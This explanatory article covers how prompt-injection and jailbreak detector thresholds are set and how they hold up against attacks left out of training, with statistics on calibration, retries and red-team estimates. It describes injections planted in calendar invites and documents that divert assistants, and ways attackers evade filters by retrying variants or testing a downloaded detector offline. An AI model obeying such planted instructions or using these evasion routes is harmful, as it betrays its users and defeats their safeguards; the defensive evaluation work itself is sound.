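# Do AI detection thresholds hold against new attacks? Testing, certification and liability

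## What a detection threshold is and who relies on it

An AI detector is a model that scores how likely an input is to be an attack. The detection threshold is the score at or above which the detector raises an alarm or blocks the input. Filters in front of chatbots work this way, and so do many malware scanners, the checks that tell a live face from a photograph, and the programs that look for signs of forgery in a video. In each case, somebody sets the threshold in advance using harmless inputs and known attacks, but customers buy the detector to catch later attacks. Whether the threshold still works against those attacks depends on the detector, but people's conclusions also depend on which test they ran and what they counted as a new attack.

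### From document to alarm

An AI assistant that does chores for someone may read their e-mail, calendar and files. Anyone who can send that person a calendar invitation can put text in front of the assistant, and the text may contain an order to forward private mail. Such an order is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a language model reads that diverts the model from its user's task. (In a jailbreak, the users themselves try to make the model do something its developer forbids.) A cheap defence is a filter between the documents and the assistant. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a filter that inspects text on its way to the model and returns a verdict, while the customer's own application does the blocking. Customers can also have the filter log its alarms without blocking anything, which Google recommends as a first step.

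In a typical filter, a model gives the document a score between 0 and 1, and the software compares that score with the threshold. Reading the score as a probability is risky. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three published detectors so that 1% of harmless prompts would cross it. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.021 and 0.004. A document that scores 0.01 on all three would therefore set off only the third.

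*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives measured examples of both ways a filter can fail. In a simulated bank, a user asks the assistant to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated." and PIGuard, a freely available detector, gives that text a score of 1.00. The filter drops it and the task fails, even though there was no attack. In a simulated office, an attacker has written the description of a calendar event. When Liu raises the threshold enough to hold false alarms to 1%, almost every document of this kind gets through.

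### The two error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Here are twenty invented scores, in ascending order:

| Documents | Scores |
|---|---|
| 10 harmless | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.09, 0.13, 0.21, 0.38, 0.94 |
| 10 attacks | 0.17, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.91, 0.96, 0.99 |

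Moving the threshold down through these scores gives:

| Threshold | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.15 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

No threshold gets everything right, because the weakest attack (0.17) scores below three of the harmless documents.

A common summary of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. The attack scores higher in 90 of the table's 100 pairings of an attack with a harmless document, so the AUROC is 0.90. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to buying one. This detector still misses eight attacks in ten if the buyer will tolerate no false alarms, because one harmless document scores 0.94. Without that document, the AUROC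 rises to 0.98, and a threshold of 0.40 catches nine attacks in ten with no false alarms.

Real detectors, too, can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card compares two generations of the company's filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The older one had an AUROC of 0.987 on English prompts and caught 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The newer one has an AUROC of 0.998 and catches 97.5%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of jailbreaks. It caught 11.4% of them at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

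### How the threshold gets its value

Most developers start from the harmless side. They choose a tolerable false-positive rate, call it α, and collect a set C of harmless inputs, the calibration data. They score every input in C and set the threshold τ so that only a share α of the scores lies above it. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as a quantile:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

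where s(x) is the score of input x. For α = 1% this is the 99th percentile of the harmless scores. The developers then freeze the threshold and count how many known attacks reach it.

Harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one document in a thousand is an attack, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 documents, it catches 90 attacks and blocks 999 harmless documents, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. False alarms do more damage when the filter protects an AI assistant, because one blocked document can stop a whole task. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's simulated workplaces, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks.

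The calibration set can be too small. *PVDetector* (2026), which proposes a filter for single-purpose assistants, sets its thresholds on 100 harmless queries with a 1% allowed false-positive rate, so the one or two highest scores determine the threshold. Confidence bounds show how far such a small sample can be trusted. Calibrating on the wrong kind of data is a more serious problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then tested it on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model it was attached to. Making the two calibration sets the same size did not remove the difference.

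Sometimes no threshold lets a filter detect attacks well without blocking too many harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a filter that had a near-perfect F1 score, above 0.98, on test data from the same source as its training data (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct). The same filter blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts that touched on security. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be hard, so this rate doesn't predict how many harmless prompts the filter would block in ordinary traffic. They tried every threshold on each of their filters and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 while blocking no more than a tenth of the hard prompts.

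The formula for τ doesn't use any attacks. The procedure therefore controls the false-positive rate on inputs that resemble C, but not the detection rate, which depends on the attacks that arrive. If a new kind of attack scores low, the false-positive rate doesn't change and the operator's dashboard shows no problem. Biswas applied one fixed threshold for the larger version of Meta's newer filter to several collections. The filter caught 47% of the attacks in the collection used to set the threshold, 99% of a set of jailbreaks, and 31% of the instructions that were hidden in e-mails and tables and changed what the assistant was doing. The false-positive rate on the harmless e-mails and tables was 14.5%, against a target of 1%.

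### Four kinds of test

A detection rate means little until one knows which of four tests produced it.

- In a random split, testers shuffle one collection of inputs, train the detector on part of it and test on the rest, which answers whether the detector recognises more of what it learned from.
- In a held-out test, they keep a whole dataset, attack family or time period away from training and calibration, which answers whether the detector recognises attacks from somewhere it has never been.
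- In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the particular detector, which answers whether somebody who is trying can get past it.
- Monitoring after release answers what the detector is catching, missing and wrongly blocking in actual use.

Testing on a random split can overstate how well a detector works on new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 with a random split, but 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on that one. The share of pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt that the detectors ranked wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Many of the datasets held only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector could score well by learning what each dataset looks like. A separate model trained to identify which dataset a prompt came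 from was right 96.6% of the time.

A static test replays a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls for adaptive tests, in which attackers redesign their strategy around the defence and, just as importantly, spend considerable resources on it.

Monitoring is biased towards finding false alarms rather than missed attacks. People whose harmless documents are blocked will complain, and Google advises its customers to give them a way to do so, but a successful attack produces no complaint. Operators have to look for misses themselves, as the security company Sangfor does in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026). Its software picks out conversations that lie unusually far from anything in the training data, staff judge whether a cluster of them is a new kind of harm, and the company retrains its filter on what they confirm. Retraining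 keeps the filter current, but the version in use soon differs from the one that was tested. Monitoring AI systems after release is still a new practice. The US standards institute NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to list its gaps, barriers and open questions, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

### Three ways for an attack to be unseen

Vendors often refer to "unseen attacks", a term that covers three different things. The attack may be a new example of a family in the detector's training data, it may belong to a family absent from that data, or someone may have designed it to defeat that particular detector.

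*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured all three on the same detectors, each set to a 1% false-positive rate. These detectors look for intrusions in summaries of network traffic, so the figures do not carry over to text filters. Two of them, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Zaro built the attacks against the detector by making limited changes to known attacks, at most roughly doubling a typical traffic measurement, and kept the worst result from several search methods.

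| Detector | New examples of known families | Known attacks altered to evade detection | Families left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Zaro had not planned this comparison. The original design used altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones and added the left-out families as a sanity check, which failed. When Zaro reran three detectors on a second traffic dataset, the gap between altered attacks and left-out families appeared again, ranging from 17 to 68 percentage points.

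Detection rates for altered attacks depend on how much the attacker may change. When the attacker could change more, the convolutional network's detection rate fell to 18.7%, while both tree-based detectors stayed above 99%. Detection rates for attack families left out of training also vary between training runs. Zaro trained each detector five times on different samples of the same data. With port scans left out, the random forest caught more than 80% of them in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. A buyer or laboratory that tested the detector from one of those runs would have learned little about the others.

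Testers also have some freedom in how they define an attack family. All four detectors caught every flood of traffic sent from many machines, even when that family was left out of training. Zaro's likely explanation is that the training data still included floods from single machines, which look much the same. A tester who defines families narrowly will leave a similar attack in the training data each time and report a better result, so the definition has to be fixed before the test.

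### Who relies on the number

The buyer decides whether to install the detector, and often where to set its threshold. Google offers three levels, describes the false-positive risk of each in words from "very low" to "high", and suggests starting at the middle level for prompt injections, then moving to the level that requires the most confidence if too many harmless documents are flagged. Meta publishes rates but warns that attackers may develop ways around its filter, which it supplies "as is" under a licence that makes users solely responsible for judging whether it suits their purpose. That responsibility matters because the filter's detection rate depends on the attacks tested. Meta reports 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, while Liu measured 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4% at the same false-positive rate on three collections of planted instructions. The figures are compatible because Meta's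 benchmark consisted of direct jailbreaks. A buyer screening documents needs figures like Liu's, preferably measured on the buyer's own documents.

A certifier decides whether a particular version of a product met a written requirement, which may not cover detection. For example, Google lists independent audits and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the infrastructure under its filter, but these concern how the company runs its systems, not how many injections the filter catches. A regulator decides whether a company may put the product on the market or keep advertising it as it does. An insurer decides whether to cover the losses from a missed attack, at what premium and with which exclusions.

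A judge may have to decide both admissibility and liability. Admissibility is whether a detector's output, or an expert's account of it, is reliable enough to be heard as evidence. US federal courts assess this using the Daubert factors. Liability is whether someone must pay for a harm, which can depend on what the vendor promised, what precautions were reasonable, and whether the missed detection caused the loss.

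Suppose a certified filter lets a prompt injection through and a firm loses money. The certificate shows that one version of the filter met one standard on the day of the test. It doesn't settle whether the vendor owes damages or whether a jury will hear an expert's estimate of the filter's error rate. The vendor may owe damages if its salespeople promised more than the certificate shows, and may owe nothing if they promised less and the firm had set the threshold too high. Whether the jury hears the expert's estimate doesn't depend on how the damages claim would be decided. The insurer had to set the premium before the loss, so it needed to estimate how many attacks the filter would miss over the next year, but the only available detection rates came from attacks already collected.

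## What a test on known attacks can prove statistically

A false-positive rate can be mathematically guaranteed for future inputs, but the miss rate that the insurer needs usually cannot. The formulas for the two are nearly the same, but harmless users mostly keep writing as before, whatever the detector does, while an attacker looks for inputs that the detector misses.

### The guarantee on false alarms

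Suppose a developer has scored n harmless inputs and one more harmless input arrives. If the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (leaving ties aside). This is enough to set a threshold.

Take 200 calibration inputs and a tolerable false-positive rate α of 5%. The developer finds the 191st score from the bottom and flags anything above it. The new input sets off a false alarm only if it ranks in the top 10 of 201, which has a probability of 10/201, just under 5%. In general the cut falls at the k-th smallest score, where

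k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This is the quantile τ from the previous section with a small correction. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show that a detector calibrated this way flags a new harmless input with probability at most α, regardless of how good the model behind the score is. The correction matters for small samples. With α at 1% and fewer than 99 calibration inputs, k is larger than n and the method yields no usable threshold, so the 100 queries used to calibrate *PVDetector* are barely enough.

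The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A developer draws only one, and the resulting false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution. For 200 inputs and a 5% target, that distribution is Beta(10, 191). The table gives the range that contains the true rate for 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration inputs | Target | Range of true false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
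| 200 | 5% | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 inputs for most purposes. A customer may want to move the threshold after seeing the results, but an ordinary confidence bound does not allow for that. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate that holds for every threshold at once.

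Allowing for sampling error doesn't help if the harmless inputs change in kind, as they did when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated instructions to real users' prompts. Most of the false-positive rates they measured exceeded the upper bound of about 9% that allowed for sampling error, even after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Angelopoulos and Bates also give a bound for this case. Let ε be the total variation distance between old and new inputs, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between them. The false-positive rate then rises by at most about 2ε. If ε is 0.03, a 5% target could become a rate of about 11%. Nobody knows ε in advance, but an operator can sample recent traffic, have staff pick out the harmless inputs, and use them to reset the threshold.

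The guarantee is also an average over all harmless traffic. If 5% of that traffic comes from a firm's security staff, a filter could block everything they write and still meet a 5% limit on false alarms. Calibrating the threshold separately for each group fixes this if the software can identify which group each input comes from.

### Rare attacks and the worth of an alarm

Even a well-controlled false-positive rate doesn't tell staff how many alarms are worth their time. That depends on the precision, the share of alarms that are real:

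precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The filter in the earlier example faced one attack in a thousand documents. For half of its alarms to be real, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.09% instead of 1%. By the ranking argument, setting a threshold that strict requires at least about 1,100 harmless inputs. If one document in 100,000 is an attack, the minimum rises to about 110,000.

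Attackers decide how often they attack, so precision can change from week to week even when the detector stays the same. A team that reviews a day's inputs in one batch can target precision more directly by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers methods for doing this.

Rare attacks also make a detector's average error look small. Biswas measured how far the scores from Meta's detector were from true probabilities on a mixture of harmless documents and documents with planted scams or misinformation. The average error was 0.06, which would pass an ordinary audit, but it was 0.91 on the attacks alone. Among N inputs, m missed attacks can add at most m/N to the average, so they barely affect it when harmless documents far outnumber attacks.

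### Why misses have no such guarantee

A developer could apply the ranking argument to attacks instead. With 200 known attacks, a threshold at the 10th-lowest score would miss at most 5% of new attacks, as long as these were exchangeable with the 200. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this kind of calibration, which gives each class of input its own guarantee. The mathematics is sound, but the developer would have to give up control of the false-positive rate, since one threshold cannot be set to meet two targets.

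The assumption that future attacks will resemble the tested ones fails because attackers adapt to the detector. They try different attacks until one gets through, then reuse it and share it, so next month's attacks depend on what the detector missed this month. Harmless traffic also changes over time, but the people who send it aren't trying to exploit the detector's weaknesses.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) assumes that the harmless scores are exchangeable but allows each outlier, here an attack, to come from any distribution. The limit on false alarms therefore still holds when a new attack appears. However, a detector that assigned scores at random would also meet a 5% limit, while catching only 5% of attacks. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a filter for abusive comments, set to flag at most 10% of harmless ones, caught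 70% of the abusive ones. The theorem guarantees only the 10% limit, since the 70% was measured on one collection of comments.

When Biswas tested three detectors at fixed thresholds, reviewing borderline scores would rarely have helped staff find the missed attacks. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. In nearly every case, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less, which made them look as harmless as anything else in the traffic.

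### The rule of three

A test on known attacks can still prove something about the source of those attacks. If a detector misses a share m of them, the chance that it misses none of n independent attacks is (1 − m)^n. The largest m that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hence the name "rule of three". After 300 attacks with no misses, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. A single miss in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support a claim of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 attacks and no misses.

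The bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the test examples. Zaro's transformer detected 99.9% of attacks from known families, so if it were tested on 300 new examples from those families, it would have about a three-in-four chance of catching all of them. Its tester could then truthfully report a miss rate below 1%, although the detector missed 77% of attacks from families left out of training.

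The trials must also be independent, and testers can easily count too many of them. Anthropic's system card for the model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a test of prompt injections against an assistant that operates a web browser. Attackers had ten tries in each of 129 scenarios. No attack succeeded against the strongest safeguards, which combine a filter on incoming text with another on the assistant's actions. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.23% if each of the 1,290 tries counts as a trial, and 2.3% if each scenario counts once. The 2.3% figure is safer because ten tries at one scenario have a lot in common, but it still treats 129 hand-picked scenarios as a random sample.

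### Why the family is the unit

The same problem arises, on a larger scale, with benchmarks that contain hundreds of prompts made by each of a few methods. Here are twelve detection rates, one for each of twelve jailbreak families, which Tehabsim and colleagues measured for one detector guarding one language model at a 5% false-positive target:

0.002, 0.752, 0.956, 0.952, 0.862, 0.938, 0.876, 0.828, 0.920, 0.684, 0.727, 0.405

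The mean detection rate across the twelve attack families is 0.742. The precision of that estimate depends on what is treated as an independent trial. The detector caught 75% of the benchmark's 3,730 attack prompts, and treating each prompt as an independent trial gives a 95% interval from 73.5% to 76.3%. That interval applies only to further prompts from the same twelve families, in the same proportions.

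A buyer who expects attacks from other families needs to know how much the rates differ between families. The standard deviation across the twelve families is 0.280, so the standard error of the mean rate is 0.280/√12, or 0.081. With the usual multiplier for twelve observations, 2.20, this gives a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.92. Fewer than 30 independent prompts would give an interval that wide. Testing another 10,000 prompts from the same families would hardly narrow it.

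Twelve may be too high a count, because three of the families use the same method of persuasion, with a different language model writing the prompts for each. Merging those three leaves ten families, with a mean of 0.77 and an interval from 0.56 to 0.98.

These intervals are for the average detection rate across families, but a customer may face an attack from only one family. The ranking argument also applies to a single new family if we rank families instead of inputs. If a thirteenth family is exchangeable with the first twelve, it is equally likely to take any of the 13 places, so the chance that the detector does worse on it than on any family so far is 1/13, or about 8%. This result is of little use for this detector, because its worst rate so far is 0.002 and a new rate could be only slightly lower. The chance that the new family's rate falls below the second-worst rate, 0.405, is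 2/13, or about 15%.

A tester needs 59 randomly drawn families to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of families are worse than the worst one in the test. The chance that n randomly drawn families include none of the 5% on which the detector does worst is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. With twelve families, the tester can say with the same confidence only that the share of worse families is below about 22%.

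Few benchmarks have close to 59 families. A tester could reach that number by splitting families into variants, but the variants would not be independent, so the calculation would no longer hold. Exchangeability is also harder to defend for families than for harmless inputs. Benchmark authors collect published methods, which were usually published because they worked on an earlier system, while people invent new methods partly because detectors have been trained to catch the old ones. The 1/13 is best read as the answer under a favourable assumption.

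### What retries do to a low miss rate

An attacker rarely has to succeed at the first try. If each variant of an attack gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K variants gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when p = 1%, an attacker who makes 90 tries has about a 60% chance of getting through at least once. A 95% chance takes 299 tries. The rule of three uses the same calculation to estimate how high the miss rate could be after a test with no misses. If a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test, its miss rate could still be almost 1% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate an attacker with 300 variants has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

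A filter normally gives the same text the same score each time, so an attacker has to vary the text to get past it. The language model behind the filter can respond differently to the same text, because its answers vary by chance. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to an older model, Llama 2. A second language model, acting as judge, found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. A cruder check, which looks only for refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes. Each retry gives the attacker another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to make a mistake, so a cumulative success rate needs an especially reliable judge.

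Real attack attempts are seldom independent. In two other tests in its system card, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario against a model with no added safeguards. The last column shows in how many scenarios the attacker would have succeeded at least once if all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Assistant's task | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios that fell | Expected if independent |
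|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

In the screen test, about 15 tries succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate of half a percent is therefore lower than the observed rate in that scenario and higher than the rate in the other 13, where every try failed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this unevenness by letting the chance of success vary between requests according to a Beta distribution. They derive that, after many tries N, the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded is about C·N^(−a), where C and a are constants fitted to the data. This share shrinks slowly. If the average chance is still 1% but varies as Beta(0.4, 39.6), the attack succeeds on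 58% of requests within 300 tries, compared with 95% if every request had a 1% chance. After 3,000 tries, it has still failed on 18%. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, against 12 for a simple baseline. The fitted constants apply to one set of requests, one method of attack and one judge. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of tries. One method had a lower success rate than another at the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

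A tester who reports retries has to say how the tries relate to one another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks give different curves as the number of tries grows. It recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the results for all of them. Otherwise a vendor can report only the point on the curve that looks best.

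Account bans and rate limits restrict the number of tries, K, but don't change the miss rate, p. At ten tries a day, 300 tries take a month, during which the operator may notice the alarms and retrain the detector. A ban after the third alarm does more, because at a miss rate of 1% each account then has about a 3% chance of getting an attack through, and the attacker needs about 100 accounts for a 95% chance. How serious an obstacle this is depends on what an account costs and whether the operator can tell that the same person opened them all. Anthropic similarly notes that the attacker in its own tests gets far more tries than would usually be possible without somebody noticing.

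Bans also make the false-positive rate important. If 1% of harmless prompts independently set off alarms, a harmless user who sends 300 prompts has a 58% chance of setting off at least three. An operator who bans users at the third alarm would soon lose many of its most active customers, so someone has to review the alarms before a ban, or the limit has to count only alarms within a short period.

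Neither measure helps much in two common situations. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker can send a different variant to each of 300 people. When a developer releases its detector for public download, as Meta does, attackers can test 300 variants on their own computers and send only the one that passes.

### Estimating the attacks nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species their traps have missed. Suppose a red team (people hired to defeat a defence in order to test it) gets 1,000 attacks past a detector, and staff sort these into types. Let f₁ be the number of types that turned up exactly once. Good-Turing estimation puts the chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new type at

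f₁ / n

where n is the number of attacks. To see why, take one of the 1,000 attacks out at random and pretend that it has only just arrived. It looks new if no other attack shares its type, and the share of attacks for which this is true is f₁/n. If 12 types occurred once, the estimate is 1.2%.

A related formula estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) types remain undiscovered, where f₁ is the number of types that turned up once and f₂ is the number that turned up twice. With f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 6, that is at least 12 types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies this kind of estimate to language models, notes that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only types that the same sampling process could still produce.

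Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed Good-Turing estimation while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Efron and Thisted later used the same idea to estimate from Shakespeare's works that he knew at least 35,000 words he never used in them. Software testers use the method in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. If no error has appeared, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the risk that one remains undiscovered among the inputs the fuzzer can reach.

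*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that security certificates include the assessor's estimate of the chance that an attacker will find a weakness the assessor missed. The certifier would set a maximum for that chance. The estimate holds for an attacker who has no more resources than the assessor and no better fuzzer.

That condition is the hardest to carry over to AI detectors. The 1.2% estimate is the chance of seeing a new type of attack if the red team keeps working as before. An outside attacker with a different method may produce only new types. A fault that one input in a million triggers is minor in ordinary software use, but an attacker who finds such an input will use it every time.

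The attacks in a test are also not independent. A red team that finds a successful attack tends to produce more of the same type, which raises n but leaves f₁ unchanged, so the estimate falls without any search for new types. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture estimates for fuzzing partly for this reason and partly because testers often cannot tell whether two crashes come from the same fault. Staff who sort attacks into types have the same difficulty, and they can lower the estimate just by using broader categories.

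The method can fail badly on a benchmark, as the twelve families above show. The smallest family has 19 prompts, so f₁, the number of families that occur only once, is zero, and so is the estimated chance of meeting a new family. The estimate is zero because the benchmark was built by choosing a few attack methods and collecting many prompts for each.

A red-team campaign that records every success in order provides better data. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking an estimate by repeating it with different sampling units, which for a red team could be single attacks, testers or days of work. If the estimates differ widely, none of them deserves much trust. Even if they agree, a high estimate is stronger evidence than a low one, because a team that keeps finding new types of attack has shown that the detector has gaps left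 to find, while a team that has stopped finding them may only have run out of ideas.

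## Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors tested on attacks left out of training

Prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors do worse on datasets and kinds of attack that their developers kept out of training. How much worse depends on what testers leave out and how they set the threshold. In three studies from 2026, Fomin left out whole datasets, Biswas kept the threshold from one kind of attack when testing others, and Tehabsim and colleagues changed the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, then counted detections for each attack family.

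### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's detector takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while processing a prompt. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets because they shared a task, then trained the detector 17 times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing on it. The pooled scores from all 17 rounds give the AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 for a random split.

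Six of the datasets come with official test sets, but these were no better than the random split at revealing the detector's weakness on attacks left out of training. The AUROC on them was 0.997, because the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. The table shows the detector's accuracy on four of the six.

| Dataset | Contents | Official test set | Whole dataset left out |
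|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

For the Enron e-mails, accuracy is the share that the detector didn't flag. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron e-mails and 17.4% when it had trained on none, a difference that would matter to anyone buying a filter for an e-mail assistant.

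A likely reason is the shortcut mentioned earlier. Enron holds only harmless text and Mosscap only attacks, so a detector can classify text from either one correctly just by recognising the dataset. The classifier that identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, used a re-encoded version of the activations designed to be easier to interpret. A similar classifier was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations, which were the ones used to get the AUROC of 0.912.

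The activations could contain this information without the detector relying on it. To find out, Fomin trained a detector on the re-encoded features and compared its weights between rounds. If feature j has weight w_j when every dataset is in training and w_j^(−i) when dataset i is missing, its retention is

r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half of their weight when one particular dataset was left out. Deleting all 14 lowered the average AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the drop. Single-class datasets don't account for all of the drop, since accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a real mixture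 of attacks and harmless prompts.

The standard remedies are meant to remove information about the dataset while keeping information about the attack. Fomin tried seven, without tuning them exhaustively, and they changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The three that gave more weight to small datasets or rare attack categories made results slightly worse. Training the detector against a second classifier that identified the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results were unstable from run to run.

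Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from was the most informative failure. It raised accuracy on one collection of e-mail attacks by 21.4 points but lowered accuracy on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks in tool outputs, by 34.4 points. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap with information about the attack. For instance, an instruction inside a tool's reply is what makes an InjecAgent prompt an attack, but it also distinguishes that collection from most of the others.

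The drop also depends on how much related material stays in training. When Fomin left out both collections of plainly harmful requests together, instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two resemble each other. For jailbreaks, the same change made a difference of one percentage point. The drop also varies with the language model whose activations the detector uses. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the detector caught 98.9% of its attacks with activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and none with activations from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

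The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets, so no single threshold suited them all. An operator would need labelled attacks from the new source to know which threshold to use.

### Carrying one threshold to other attacks

Biswas tested three detectors as customers receive them, without retraining. One came from the company Protect AI, and the other two were the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's newer filter. Biswas froze each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts, and the table gives the results at that threshold. "Task hijacks" are instructions, planted in documents, that change what the assistant does but contain nothing harmful themselves.

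| | Protect AI | Meta, 86M | Meta, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Direct injections, same collection as the threshold | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Task hijacks planted in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | |
| Documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
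| Prompts containing typical attack words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

All three detectors missed more than half of the attacks in the collection that supplied the threshold, so the new kinds of attack are only part of the problem. The miss rates also understate how poorly the detectors performed, because the false-positive rate on documents was no longer 1%. Protect AI's detector did worse than random choice, flagging a larger share of the harmless documents than of those containing a hijack.

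Resetting the threshold doesn't fix these detectors. When Biswas reset it using the harmless documents themselves, to restore a false-positive rate of 1%, the miss rate for task hijacks rose to between 96% and 100%. The scores of attacks and harmless documents overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

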